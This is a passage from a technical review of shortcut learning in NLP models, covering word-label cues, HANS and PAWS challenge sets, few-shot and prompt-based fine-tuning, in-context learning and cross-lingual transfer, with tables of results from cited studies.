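The test rests on the strict view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Gardner and colleagues defend this view by pointing out that a competent reader also understands "not amazing". In a footnote, they accept that some strong correlations are not artefacts. For instance, when a phrase starting with "of" follows "have" and a noun, it nearly always modifies the noun, as in "have a cup of tea".

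Jacob Eisenstein of Google replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that ordinary language almost always has links between words and labels. In his toy grammar, every sentence has a subject, a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable sentences. Of the favourable ones, 90 are like "The pizza was delicious" and 10 are like "The pizza wasn't disappointing". Of the unfavourable ones, 70 are like "The pizza was disappointing" and 30 are like "The pizza wasn't delicious". Then 30 of the 40 sentences with a negation (75%) are unfavourable, and 90 of the 120 with a favourable adjective (also 75%) are favourable.

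People negate more often when they complain, so both correlations appear even though nobody has written biased sentences here. They disappear only if exactly half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation. A link between "pizza" and praise would be different, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the opinion unchanged. That kind of correlation is worth removing, and Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to identify it. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar objection to the strict view.

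A correlation between "nicht" and low ratings is therefore not a defect in a set of German reviews, though a model that relied on that word alone would be flawed. Eisenstein also observes that neither his criterion nor that of Gardner and colleagues gives a reason to distrust "not" more than "delicious", although most people would prefer a model to connect the opinion with the adjective.

### Which fitting rule an encoder adopts

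When two rules fit the training data equally well, testing a model on examples where they give different answers shows which one it follows. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks to test this by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every negative sentence has neither. Each test sentence has one feature without the other. The score runs from 1, if the model always follows the grammatical rule, to −1, if it always follows the surface rule.

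"Learning Which Features Matter" describes fine-tuning 13 versions of RoBERTa. Twelve were pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the thirteenth was the published base model, pretrained on about 30 billion. Most could learn each grammatical or surface feature when no other feature predicted the labels, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical features. When a grammatical feature and a surface feature both fit every training label, only the published model showed any consistent preference for the grammatical one, and even it often learned the surface one. The other models mostly learned the surface feature, even in tasks where they could represent the grammatical feature well.

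Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models pretrained on a billion words needed between 10 and 30 counterexamples to switch to the grammatical rule, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100. Models pretrained on a million words never switched completely.

How much the models relied on a surface feature depended heavily on the kind of feature. Most did not rely on sentence length but relied strongly on capital letters. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", the published model usually followed the grammatical rule instead, even with no counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. So a well-pretrained encoder does not automatically rely on a word just because it fits the labels. However, "the" expresses no opinion, and an encoder fine-tuned on reviews may be more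 likely to rely on a word such as "terrible".

These experiments used only English, so they don't show whether multilingual encoders rely on word cues more in some languages than in others. mBERT's pretraining included far less Swahili than English. If an encoder needs a lot of text in a language before it tends to rely on grammar over word cues in that language, the risk is greater for languages with small Wikipedias. If the tendency carries over from English, those languages may not be at greater risk.

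In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict whether a fine-tuned model would rely on the cue or the intended feature. They based the prediction on how easily a classifier can extract each feature from the pretrained model and on how much the training data contradict the cue, measured as the share of training examples that have the cue but lack the intended feature.

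Minimum description length (MDL) measures how easily a feature can be extracted. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the texts. A classifier trains on a first block of labelled texts, and its predictions help compress the labels of the next block. It then trains on that block too, and the process repeats until all the labels are sent. If the classifier becomes accurate quickly, the remaining labels take few bits. An easily extracted feature therefore has a low MDL, and the ratio MDL(cue) / MDL(intended feature) is high when the intended feature is easy to extract compared with the cue.

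Their first experiment used a small network without pretraining and sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, counterexamples in 0.1% of the training data were enough for a perfect score. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers match, its MDL was about a thousand times that of the cue, and the network kept using the cue even when much of the data contradicted it.

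The second experiment used 20 sets of about 2,000 English sentences, and pretrained models had to tell the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. In one set the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, because "not" is in the wrong place to permit "ever". For each set, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest share of counterexamples at which a model became nearly perfect. This share had a rank correlation with the MDL ratio of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for the text-generating model T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, models used it even if the training data contained no counterexamples.

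Fine-tuned models tend to use features that are easier to extract, but this correlation doesn't prove that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in models trained by reward, so the relationship isn't limited to ordinary fine-tuning.

This may explain part of the PAWS-X results. The presence of a word is among the easiest features for an encoder to extract, but an encoder that has never trained on the task has difficulty telling whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning on thousands of English pairs presumably makes this comparison easier. The German pairs in a bucket could then activate a rule the model already has, and it would be less likely to learn a word cue instead. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such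 an intermediate task but did not test it.

Some support comes from generative models given ambiguous examples in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with inference pairs whose labels were consistent with both entailment and a shallow feature such as word overlap. The version without instruction training tended to follow the shallow feature, while the instruction-trained version tended to follow entailment, possibly because its training had included similar tasks.

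No general theory yet predicts these preferences. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (November 2026) lists describing the preferences of different architectures without running experiments as an open problem.

### Rare counterexamples, learned late

The English inference data contain a few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and these pairs matter a great deal. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) count 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 247 non-paraphrases in the Quora question pairs with exactly the same words. For MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched words differently.

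They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 passes over the data, five times with different seeds. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test data and on the challenge sets:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS from Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
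| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS. To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. Pretraining had apparently helped the models learn from these rare counterexamples.

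The published RoBERTa model did better than this on some of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, where it relied on grammar even without counterexamples in its training data. The two results are compatible, because deciding whether one sentence follows from another is much harder than identifying the form of a main verb.

Pretraining did little for PAWS, even though the Quora pairs also contain counterexamples. The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on challenge data, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS reached only about 90% even with 12,000 examples. HANS sentences come from a few dozen templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complicated grammar.

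Models also learn counterexamples late. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes over the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may keep a model that relies on overlap more than necessary. Zhao and colleagues trained on English for ten passes but chose the final model by its ordinary English accuracy, which doesn't account for this late learning.

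A small bucket is unlikely to contain any of the relevant counterexamples. A random draw of 24 pairs from MNLI would have about a 4% chance of including even one of the 727 counterexamples. Common cues can also look infallible in a small bucket. If a cue is right 89% of the time and occurs in four of the examples, there is a 63% chance that it is right in all four.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, claim that models learn shortcut words early in training. They first ranked words by a version of mutual information that favours frequent ones:

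LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) · log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

The top 5% for each label are mostly numbers, punctuation and words such as "not" and "the". An attribution method then estimated how much each word contributed to BERT's prediction. In 25% of MNLI training examples, the word that contributed most was in the top 5%, and in 66% at least one of the three largest contributors was. But frequent words and punctuation make up much of any English text, so words picked at random would often be in the top 5% too.

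To test whether models learn shortcuts first, Du and colleagues divided MNLI into a half with strong shortcuts and a half with weak ones, then trained BERT on the strong half followed by the weak half. Validation accuracy rose quickly during training on the strong half and fell when BERT moved on to the weak half. This test is partly circular, because one criterion for a strong shortcut was that BERT treated the example the same way after one pass through the data as at the end of training, which already selects examples that a model learns early. The slow progress on counterexamples in Tu and colleagues' experiments is better evidence that models learn shortcuts first.

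Another of their experiments shows how heavily a model can rely on a cue that nothing in its training data contradicts. They put an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI. A small version of BERT trained on these data scored 82.0% on ordinary examples, almost the same as before. But when every hypothesis in a harder test set began with the mark, the model answered "entailment" every time.

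### How fine-tuning distorts features

A small sample can also change how a model treats words that the sample doesn't contain. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* for a simple network whose output is v · Bx, where *x* is the input, *B* turns it into features, and *v* is the classifier on top. Training adjusts *B* only in the directions that occur in the training inputs, but the change to *v* affects all inputs.

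As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model measures how serious a complaint is, and "kaputt" ("broken") and "defekt" ("faulty") should each count as 1. Pretraining has given both words a feature value of 1, but the new classifier starts with a multiplier of 0.5. The only training text contains "kaputt".

- If training changes only the classifier, the multiplier rises to 1, and both words count correctly.
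- If training changes everything, the multiplier rises to 0.83 and the value of "kaputt" to 1.20. Their product is 1, so the training text is right. But "defekt" still has the value 1 and now counts as only 0.83.

The model now fits its sample perfectly, but it has become inconsistent about two words that pretraining treated alike. A classifier that starts at the correct multiplier avoids this problem because nothing is left to adjust. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the classifier alone first, then the whole network.

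In tests on images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on images like those in the training data, compared with 82.9% for training the classifier alone. But on ten test sets that differed from the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and training the classifier alone averaged 66.2%. Training in two steps gave the best results on both, 85.7% and 68.9%. Stopping early did not solve the problem, even when the unfamiliar images were used to decide when to stop.

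Few-shot transfer already resembles the two-step method, since the German stage starts from a classifier trained on English. By this theory, training on 40 German reviews should damage an English-trained model less than one with a random classifier. The theory also makes the frozen-encoder experiment with German reviews look incomplete. Training the whole network gained slightly more than training the classifier alone, but only on reviews similar to the bucket, where Kumar and colleagues would expect it to do better. Their training sets had at least 20,000 images, so the pattern may not extend to a few dozen texts.

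In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) examine where in a network a shortcut arises, also using images. They made shortcuts deliberately, for example by blending into each photo's corner a digit that nearly always matched its class. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on these photos and the others on clean ones, where the digit was random.

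When only the final layer received clean images, 67% to 88% of the extra errors disappeared, depending on the dataset and the network. When every block except the final layer received clean images, at least 82% disappeared. The shortcut therefore needed both lower layers that made the cue prominent and a final layer that had learned to rely on it. The lower layers that mattered most varied with the cue and the type of network.

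Counterexamples had a large effect here too. Trained on clean photos, one of the networks misclassified 3.4% of clean test photos. When the digit matched the class in 15 of every 16 training photos, its error rate was 8.6%. When the digit matched in 127 of every 128, the error rate was 17.5%.

If language encoders behave the same way, training only the classifier on a bucket would create few new shortcuts, unless the encoder already emphasises the cue. An encoder trained on English inference data probably emphasises it already.

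### Cues from the sample and cues from the dataset

A sample cue is a word that looks predictive because of an accident in one bucket, while a dataset cue is predictive throughout a collection because of how people wrote or chose the texts. More data of the same kind removes sample cues but makes dataset cues easier to learn.

Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of biased writing. Someone composes examples in which a word is equally common under both labels, but whenever the word comes with the less expected label, discards the example with probability *r* and writes another. For every example of the expected label that survives, 1 − *r* of the other kind do, so the share with the expected label is

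p = 1 / (2 − r).

If the writer discards half of the unexpected examples, *p* is two thirds, however many examples the writer produces. The table compares a word with this *p* to an unrelated one. The ranges are one standard deviation either side of the average.

| Occurrences of the word | Unrelated word: share with the label | Biased word: share with the label | Average z of the biased word |
|---|---|---|---|
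| 4 | 50% ± 25 | 67% ± 24 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 50% ± 5 | 67% ± 5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 50% ± 0.5 | 67% ± 0.5 | 33 |

With four occurrences, the two words are almost indistinguishable, and the biased word has about a 41% chance of looking neutral or biased in the wrong direction. With 10,000 occurrences, the difference would be obvious. Consistent with this, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer suspicious words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole dataset, although both reflect the same crowd workers' habits.

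Models trained on very small buckets should therefore mostly learn chance patterns, which differ from one bucket to the next. As K grows, these should fade, and models should mostly learn patterns that hold across the collection. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did find in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* that reliance on word overlap grew with K in English, which they attribute to a lack of counterexamples. But a larger sample from the same source also contains more counterexamples in absolute terms, and a good encoder may eventually learn from them.

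Drawing a second bucket is an easy way to expose a sample cue, because a chance correlation is unlikely to recur. It doesn't help with a dataset cue, which the second bucket and the test set will probably share. For example, the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation is associated with contradiction in inference data written by crowd workers, but not in text produced under more natural conditions. Exposing a dataset cue requires texts from a different source, or test examples written to contradict the cue.

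## Prompt-based fine-tuning from zero to 512 examples per class

The overlap rule is a dataset cue, and HANS and PAWS contain many examples that contradict it. Testing a model on these datasets after training it on increasingly large samples should show how soon it adopts the rule. Utama and colleagues did this in English with RoBERTa-large. They also tested the model before training it on any labelled examples, by having it fill in a blank.

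### Turning a sentence pair into a missing word

Ordinary fine-tuning adds a classifier with random weights, so the network's answers mean nothing until training has adjusted them. Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the blank-filling layer from pretraining instead. Software joins the premise, a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis into one text, such as "A woman is slicing bread in her kitchen? ___, someone is preparing food." The network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the researchers compare three of them: "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. The predicted label is

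ŷ = argmax_y p( v(y) | text with the blank ),

where v(y) is the word that stands for label *y*.

The pretraining text presumably contains enough questions followed by "yes" or "no" for the network to do better than chance at this. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights, without adding new ones, to raise the probability of the right word for each labelled example.

Here, "zero-shot" means that the prompted model has had no labelled examples of the task in any language, whereas in zero-shot transfer between languages, the model has already trained on thousands of English ones.

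### RoBERTa-large at seven sample sizes

Utama and colleagues trained on MNLI, SNLI and the Quora question pairs. For each dataset they doubled K from 16 up to 512, drew five random samples at each size, and took the median result. They tested the MNLI models on HANS and the question-pair models on PAWS. For SNLI they used the Scramble Test, which has pairs such as "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Anna". The table gives F1 for the question pairs and accuracy for the inference tests:

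| Training | MNLI | HANS | Question pairs | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt, 512 per class | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| New classifier, 512 per class | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training made the model much better on ordinary pairs but worse on all three challenge sets. On the HANS overlap pairs, median accuracy reached 100% where the overlap rule gives the right answer and fell below 10% where it gives the wrong one, a gap that the HANS average does not show. Models with a new classifier instead of a prompt did slightly worse on every test, so prompting does not cause the problem, but it does not prevent it either.

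The decline also occurred with other models and prompts. RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT started between 55% and 58% on HANS and ended at about 50%. With three other prompts, RoBERTa-large started at about 62% and ended between 53% and 56%.

A larger sample also means more training steps, so Utama and colleagues varied the number of steps separately. They trained on 32 examples per class for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 per class for one to nine passes. Accuracy on the HANS counterexamples dropped in the first few passes and then stayed low. They conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of steps.

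### Was the untrained model robust?

According to Utama and colleagues, fine-tuning destroys some of the model's initial ability to ignore overlap. But the high zero-shot scores could also arise because the model seldom predicts "entailment", which would make it right on most of the counterexamples whether or not it can ignore overlap. The scoring makes this more likely, because HANS has only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", and Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" to get the second. A model that gave "yes", "maybe" and "no" equal probability would always predict "not entailed".

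The overall HANS score provides a partial check. Half of the pairs are entailed, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, and one that guesses at random scores 50% on average, however often it guesses "entailment". A score of 62.6% therefore requires some ability to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, but the ability is modest. At that score, if the model got 90% of the non-entailed pairs right, it would get only 35% of the entailed ones right.

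Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, repeated the experiment with BERT-base and report the two halves of HANS separately:

| K | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT answered "entailment" for 57.5% of the entailed pairs and 46.9% of the others. It did not avoid that answer, so the less flattering explanation is wrong for this model. But BERT was barely better than chance, so it had little ability to lose. Fine-tuning made it answer "entailment" almost every time.

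RoBERTa-large started with a higher overall HANS score, which fell from 12.6 points above chance to 4.8, a real loss. The fall below 10% on the overlap counterexamples overstates this loss because it also reflects the model's growing tendency to answer "entailment".

The PAWS result is weaker evidence of a loss. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, report that 28% of the pairs in PAWS and 37% of the ordinary question pairs are duplicates. A model that always answers "duplicate" would therefore have an accuracy of 28% and an F1 of about 44 on PAWS. Utama and colleagues label their PAWS scores F1, but the 29.6 after training looks much more like the accuracy of such a model. If the scores are accuracies, the 51.8 before training is about what a coin toss would achieve. On the ordinary question pairs, the untrained model's F1 of 35.4 is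 below the 42 or so expected from a coin toss. The model probably couldn't recognise paraphrases before training, and training taught it to rely on word overlap.

### How so few examples teach the overlap rule

By K = 32, BERT had gained only five points on MNLI but was already following the overlap rule almost without exception. Pairs with complete overlap are so rare in MNLI that the 96 training pairs at K = 32 would contain fewer than one on average. The 1,536 pairs at K = 512 would contain only about eight that fit the rule and one that contradicts it.

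More likely, BERT learned from ordinary pairs that more overlap makes entailment more probable, and applied this to pairs with complete overlap. This account fits another experiment by Rajaee and colleagues, who trained BERT on all of MNLI and sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. With complete overlap, BERT got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right and 13.3% of the others. With some overlap but less than 20%, it got 55.5% of the entailed pairs right and 96.7% of the others. So it also treats low overlap as evidence against entailment, a tendency that HANS can't detect.

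The bias towards "entailment" mostly disappeared as soon as one or two words differed. BERT correctly classified 83% of the non-entailed pairs with between 80% and complete overlap. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' result for similar MNLI pairs, but both results have the same weakness, which is that a single new word can reveal the answer.

Rajaee and colleagues also tried samples balanced across four levels of overlap. At K = 512, this raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 0.1% to 15.8% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 100% to 86.8%. Overall accuracy on HANS was 51.3%, still close to chance, and accuracy on MNLI was eight points lower than with ordinary samples. Balancing made BERT predict "entailment" less often but did little to improve its ability to distinguish entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

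### Sixteen examples per class

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, used the same model as Utama and colleagues, RoBERTa-large, with K = 16. After training on 48 MNLI pairs, it got 98.7% of the entailed HANS pairs right and 7.4% of the non-entailed pairs (9.3% for the overlap rule, 3.9% for the subsequence rule and 8.9% for the constituent rule), averaged over three runs. Utama and colleagues describe a gradual decline as K grows, but most of it can already occur with 16 examples per class.

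Training on SNLI gave less extreme results, with 91.3% on the entailed pairs and 31.7% on the others. The average on the overlap counterexamples was 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs, so the results depended heavily on chance.

To test whether the model used word order, Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence. The MNLI-trained model still predicted "entailment" for about nine in ten pairs in both halves of HANS. They conclude that it hardly relies on meaning, but the result supports only the narrower claim that it hardly relies on word order in these pairs. It may still use the meanings of individual words, which shuffling preserves and which matter little when both sentences contain the same words.

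Kavumba and colleagues' evidence on cues in the hypothesis alone is less reliable. They report that RoBERTa, trained on MNLI hypotheses without premises, classified 90.1% of test pairs correctly, far more than Gururangan and colleagues' classifier did. But *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports 89.3% for RoBERTa-large with both sentences. A model can't plausibly do better without the premise than with it, so the 90.1% is probably a mistake. Kavumba and colleagues used this classifier to divide the MNLI test pairs into those with and without cues. Their few-shot model scored 69.5% on the pairs with cues and 38.6% on those without, but the classifier may just have separated easy pairs from hard ones. Their hypothesis-only result for SNLI, 71.9%, is in line with other work, and the gap there was smaller (82.2% against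 67.1%).

They also tested COPA, in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event from two options. They split the items into those that a model can solve from the options alone and those that it can't. With eight training examples, RoBERTa-large scored 79.1% on the first group and 77.4% on the second. With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% and 80.0%. The model therefore made little use of cues in the options with eight examples, and somewhat more with 100. One would expect this of dataset cues that are weaker than word overlap.

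### What happens beyond 512

Reliance on overlap does not keep growing with the size of the sample. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders on all of MNLI, six times each, and report the median accuracy on the overlap pairs in HANS:

| Model | Passes over MNLI | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
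| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

RoBERTa-large correctly classifies fewer than one in ten of these counterexamples after training on 512 examples per class, but more than four in five after one pass over the full dataset. The full dataset contains hundreds of counterexamples to learn from, while the small sample contains about one. This difference would also explain why extra passes helped here but not in Utama and colleagues' experiment.

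BERT-base improved much less than its score on the non-entailed pairs suggests. Its average over the entailed and non-entailed halves rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, so it mainly learned to answer "entailment" less often. Both RoBERTa models learned to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

More training data of the usual kind can stop a model from relying on the overlap rule on HANS, but it did little for PAWS. After training on all the ordinary question pairs, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 19.0% of the PAWS non-paraphrases after one pass and 23.9% after six.

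### Keeping weights close to their pretrained values

Utama and colleagues treat the decline on challenge sets as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. This is close to Kumar and colleagues' concern about fine-tuning that distorts pretrained features. Their remedy is to penalise changes to the weights. The model minimises

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

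where L_task is the ordinary training loss, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i* and θᵢ* its pretrained value. With their setting of λ = 5,000, moving one weight by 0.01 adds 0.25 to the penalty before the factor 1 − α. The value of α rises along an S-shaped curve and passes one half after 60% of the training steps. The penalty therefore counts most at the beginning, and the labelled examples count most at the end.

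The formula simplifies an earlier method called elastic weight consolidation, which penalises a weight more if the original task depends on it heavily. Estimating that dependence requires the original training data, so Utama and colleagues penalise all weights equally. They also tried freezing the lower layers of the network, which has 24. All the results below are for 512 examples per class:

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Question pairs | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
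|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Weight penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty restored 5.4 of the 7.8 points that the model had lost on HANS during training, but it lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. Since HANS is balanced, answering "entailment" less often can't produce such a gain by itself. The benefit was largest on the overlap pairs and at intermediate sample sizes such as K = 32. Freezing 18 layers did slightly better on HANS, but it reduced MNLI accuracy by almost eight points and also worsened performance on the Scramble Test.

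On PAWS the penalty recovered about a third of the loss, but this result is harder to interpret because most PAWS pairs are not duplicates. If the scores are accuracies, a model that labeled a random fifth of the pairs "not a duplicate" and the rest "duplicate" would also score about 37%.

Some multilingual evidence is consistent with this. *Prompt tuning* trains a few added vectors while keeping the pretrained weights fixed. *Prompt-Tuning Can Be Much Better Than Fine-Tuning on Cross-lingual Understanding* (2022) reports that this changes sentence representations less than full fine-tuning does and transfers better from English to other languages. The better transfer does not by itself show that prompt-tuned models rely less on lexical overlap.

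### Examples in the prompt instead of training

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The researcher puts labelled examples and then the new case into the prompt, and the model predicts the next word. Earlier studies had found it more robust than fine-tuning, but they compared very large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods on the same English OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

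They used 16 examples in total, eight per class, and drew ten different sets. They removed the neutral pairs from MNLI, added the small inference dataset RTE, and tested on the overlap pairs in HANS. Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the result depends on how the researcher chooses among them. The table shows how many points fine-tuning was ahead on HANS:

| Model size | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on HANS | RTE, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
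|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | +9 | +12 | +12 | +15 |
| 13 billion | +8 | +11 | +11 | +14 |
| 30 billion | 0 | +10 | −2 | +6 |

At 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning largely because the model scored at chance on HANS with in-context learning. At 30 billion, the two methods were about equal unless the researchers used HANS itself to choose the fine-tuned checkpoint. Mosbach and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning on the largest model therefore holds only when the checkpoint is chosen on HANS. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the largest model scored six points higher with in-context learning than with a fine-tuned checkpoint chosen on MNLI.

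Neither method made the largest model reliable. With MNLI examples in the prompt, it averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on HANS, and it reached 72.3% on HANS with the best set of examples. The PAWS comparison shows little, because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always choosing the most common answer even on ordinary question pairs.

Larger models' HANS accuracy rose as Mosbach and colleagues increased the sample to 128 examples, while the smallest models improved only on ordinary pairs. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference from Utama and colleagues' results to the small size of RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. Model type and pretraining data differ too, so size may not be the only reason.

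Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on challenge examples may be practical even where labels are scarce. For the model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set during training. Someone adapting an encoder to German could write 50 similar examples in an afternoon.

These models date from 2022, and researchers have continued to compare fine-tuning with in-context learning since then. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) is a controlled study of both, and *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on formal languages.

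### Prompting multilingual encoders

Zhao and Schütze (2021), in *Discrete and Soft Prompting for Multilingual Models*, brought prompts to XLM-R. Both had also worked on the forty-bucket experiment. They trained the base model on a few English inference pairs and tested it on XNLI in all 15 languages. One prompt used the English words "Question" and "Answer" around the hypothesis, even when the sentences were in Thai or Swahili. Another replaced these words with four vectors that the model learned during training. The table shows average accuracy over the 15 languages and five runs:

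| K, in English | Ordinary fine-tuning | Prompt in words | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.75% | 33.24% | 36.43% |
| 16 | 33.74% | 36.43% | 38.79% |
| 64 | 39.81% | 45.65% | 43.99% |
| 256 | 53.07% | 52.51% | 53.27% |

Prompts helped most at K = 64, and their advantage had disappeared by K = 256. At K = 16, the better prompt was only five points above chance. Zhao and Schütze also trained directly on machine-translated pairs in four other languages, using translated prompts. At K = 256, the prompt in words reached 52.6% in Turkish and 47.7% in Swahili, compared with 49.4% and 42.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. They did not combine the two stages of few-shot transfer, and they measured only ordinary accuracy.

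In *Is Prompt-Based Finetuning Always Better than Vanilla Finetuning?*, Ma, Nie and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to the full English training data. XLM-R then averaged 73.8% on XNLI with a prompt and 73.6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With mBERT, the prompt added 0.7 points on XNLI and 1.9 on PAWS-X, and both gains were statistically significant. With few English examples, prompts helped most on reviews, while on XNLI they made a difference only once there were a moderate number of examples.

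Ma and colleagues also tested the models without any fine-tuning, which matters more for the overlap question. XLM-R-base averaged 35.7% on XNLI in languages other than English, hardly better than chance. Utama and colleagues got 48.2% on English MNLI from RoBERTa-base with the same prompt and label words. Prompted XLM-R therefore seems to have little initial inference ability for fine-tuning to destroy, at least outside English.

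Two later papers report gains in few-shot accuracy on XNLI over earlier methods. *Enhancing Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference by Soft Prompting with Multilingual Verbalizer* (2023) combines learned prompts with label words in several languages. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Natural Language Inference via Multilingual Prompt Translator* (2024) trains a component that converts a learned English prompt into one for the target language.

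A search found no study that follows HANS accuracy from zero to a few hundred examples in another language or with a multilingual encoder. The nearest is *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which tests XLM-R on a Chinese version of HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. An experiment on few-shot transfer would have to start from a model already trained on all of the English data. After that much training, RoBERTa-large got most of the English counterexamples to the overlap rule right. It is unknown whether then training such a model on 24 German pairs would push it back towards the overlap rule.

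## How translation changes word overlap in XNLI

XNLI's non-English pairs are translated from English. As with PAWS-X, translating the two sentences in a pair separately can reduce the number of words they share. A model that relies on this overlap may then lose accuracy in Spanish or Thai for reasons that have little to do with how well it processes the language.

### Separate translations of premise and hypothesis

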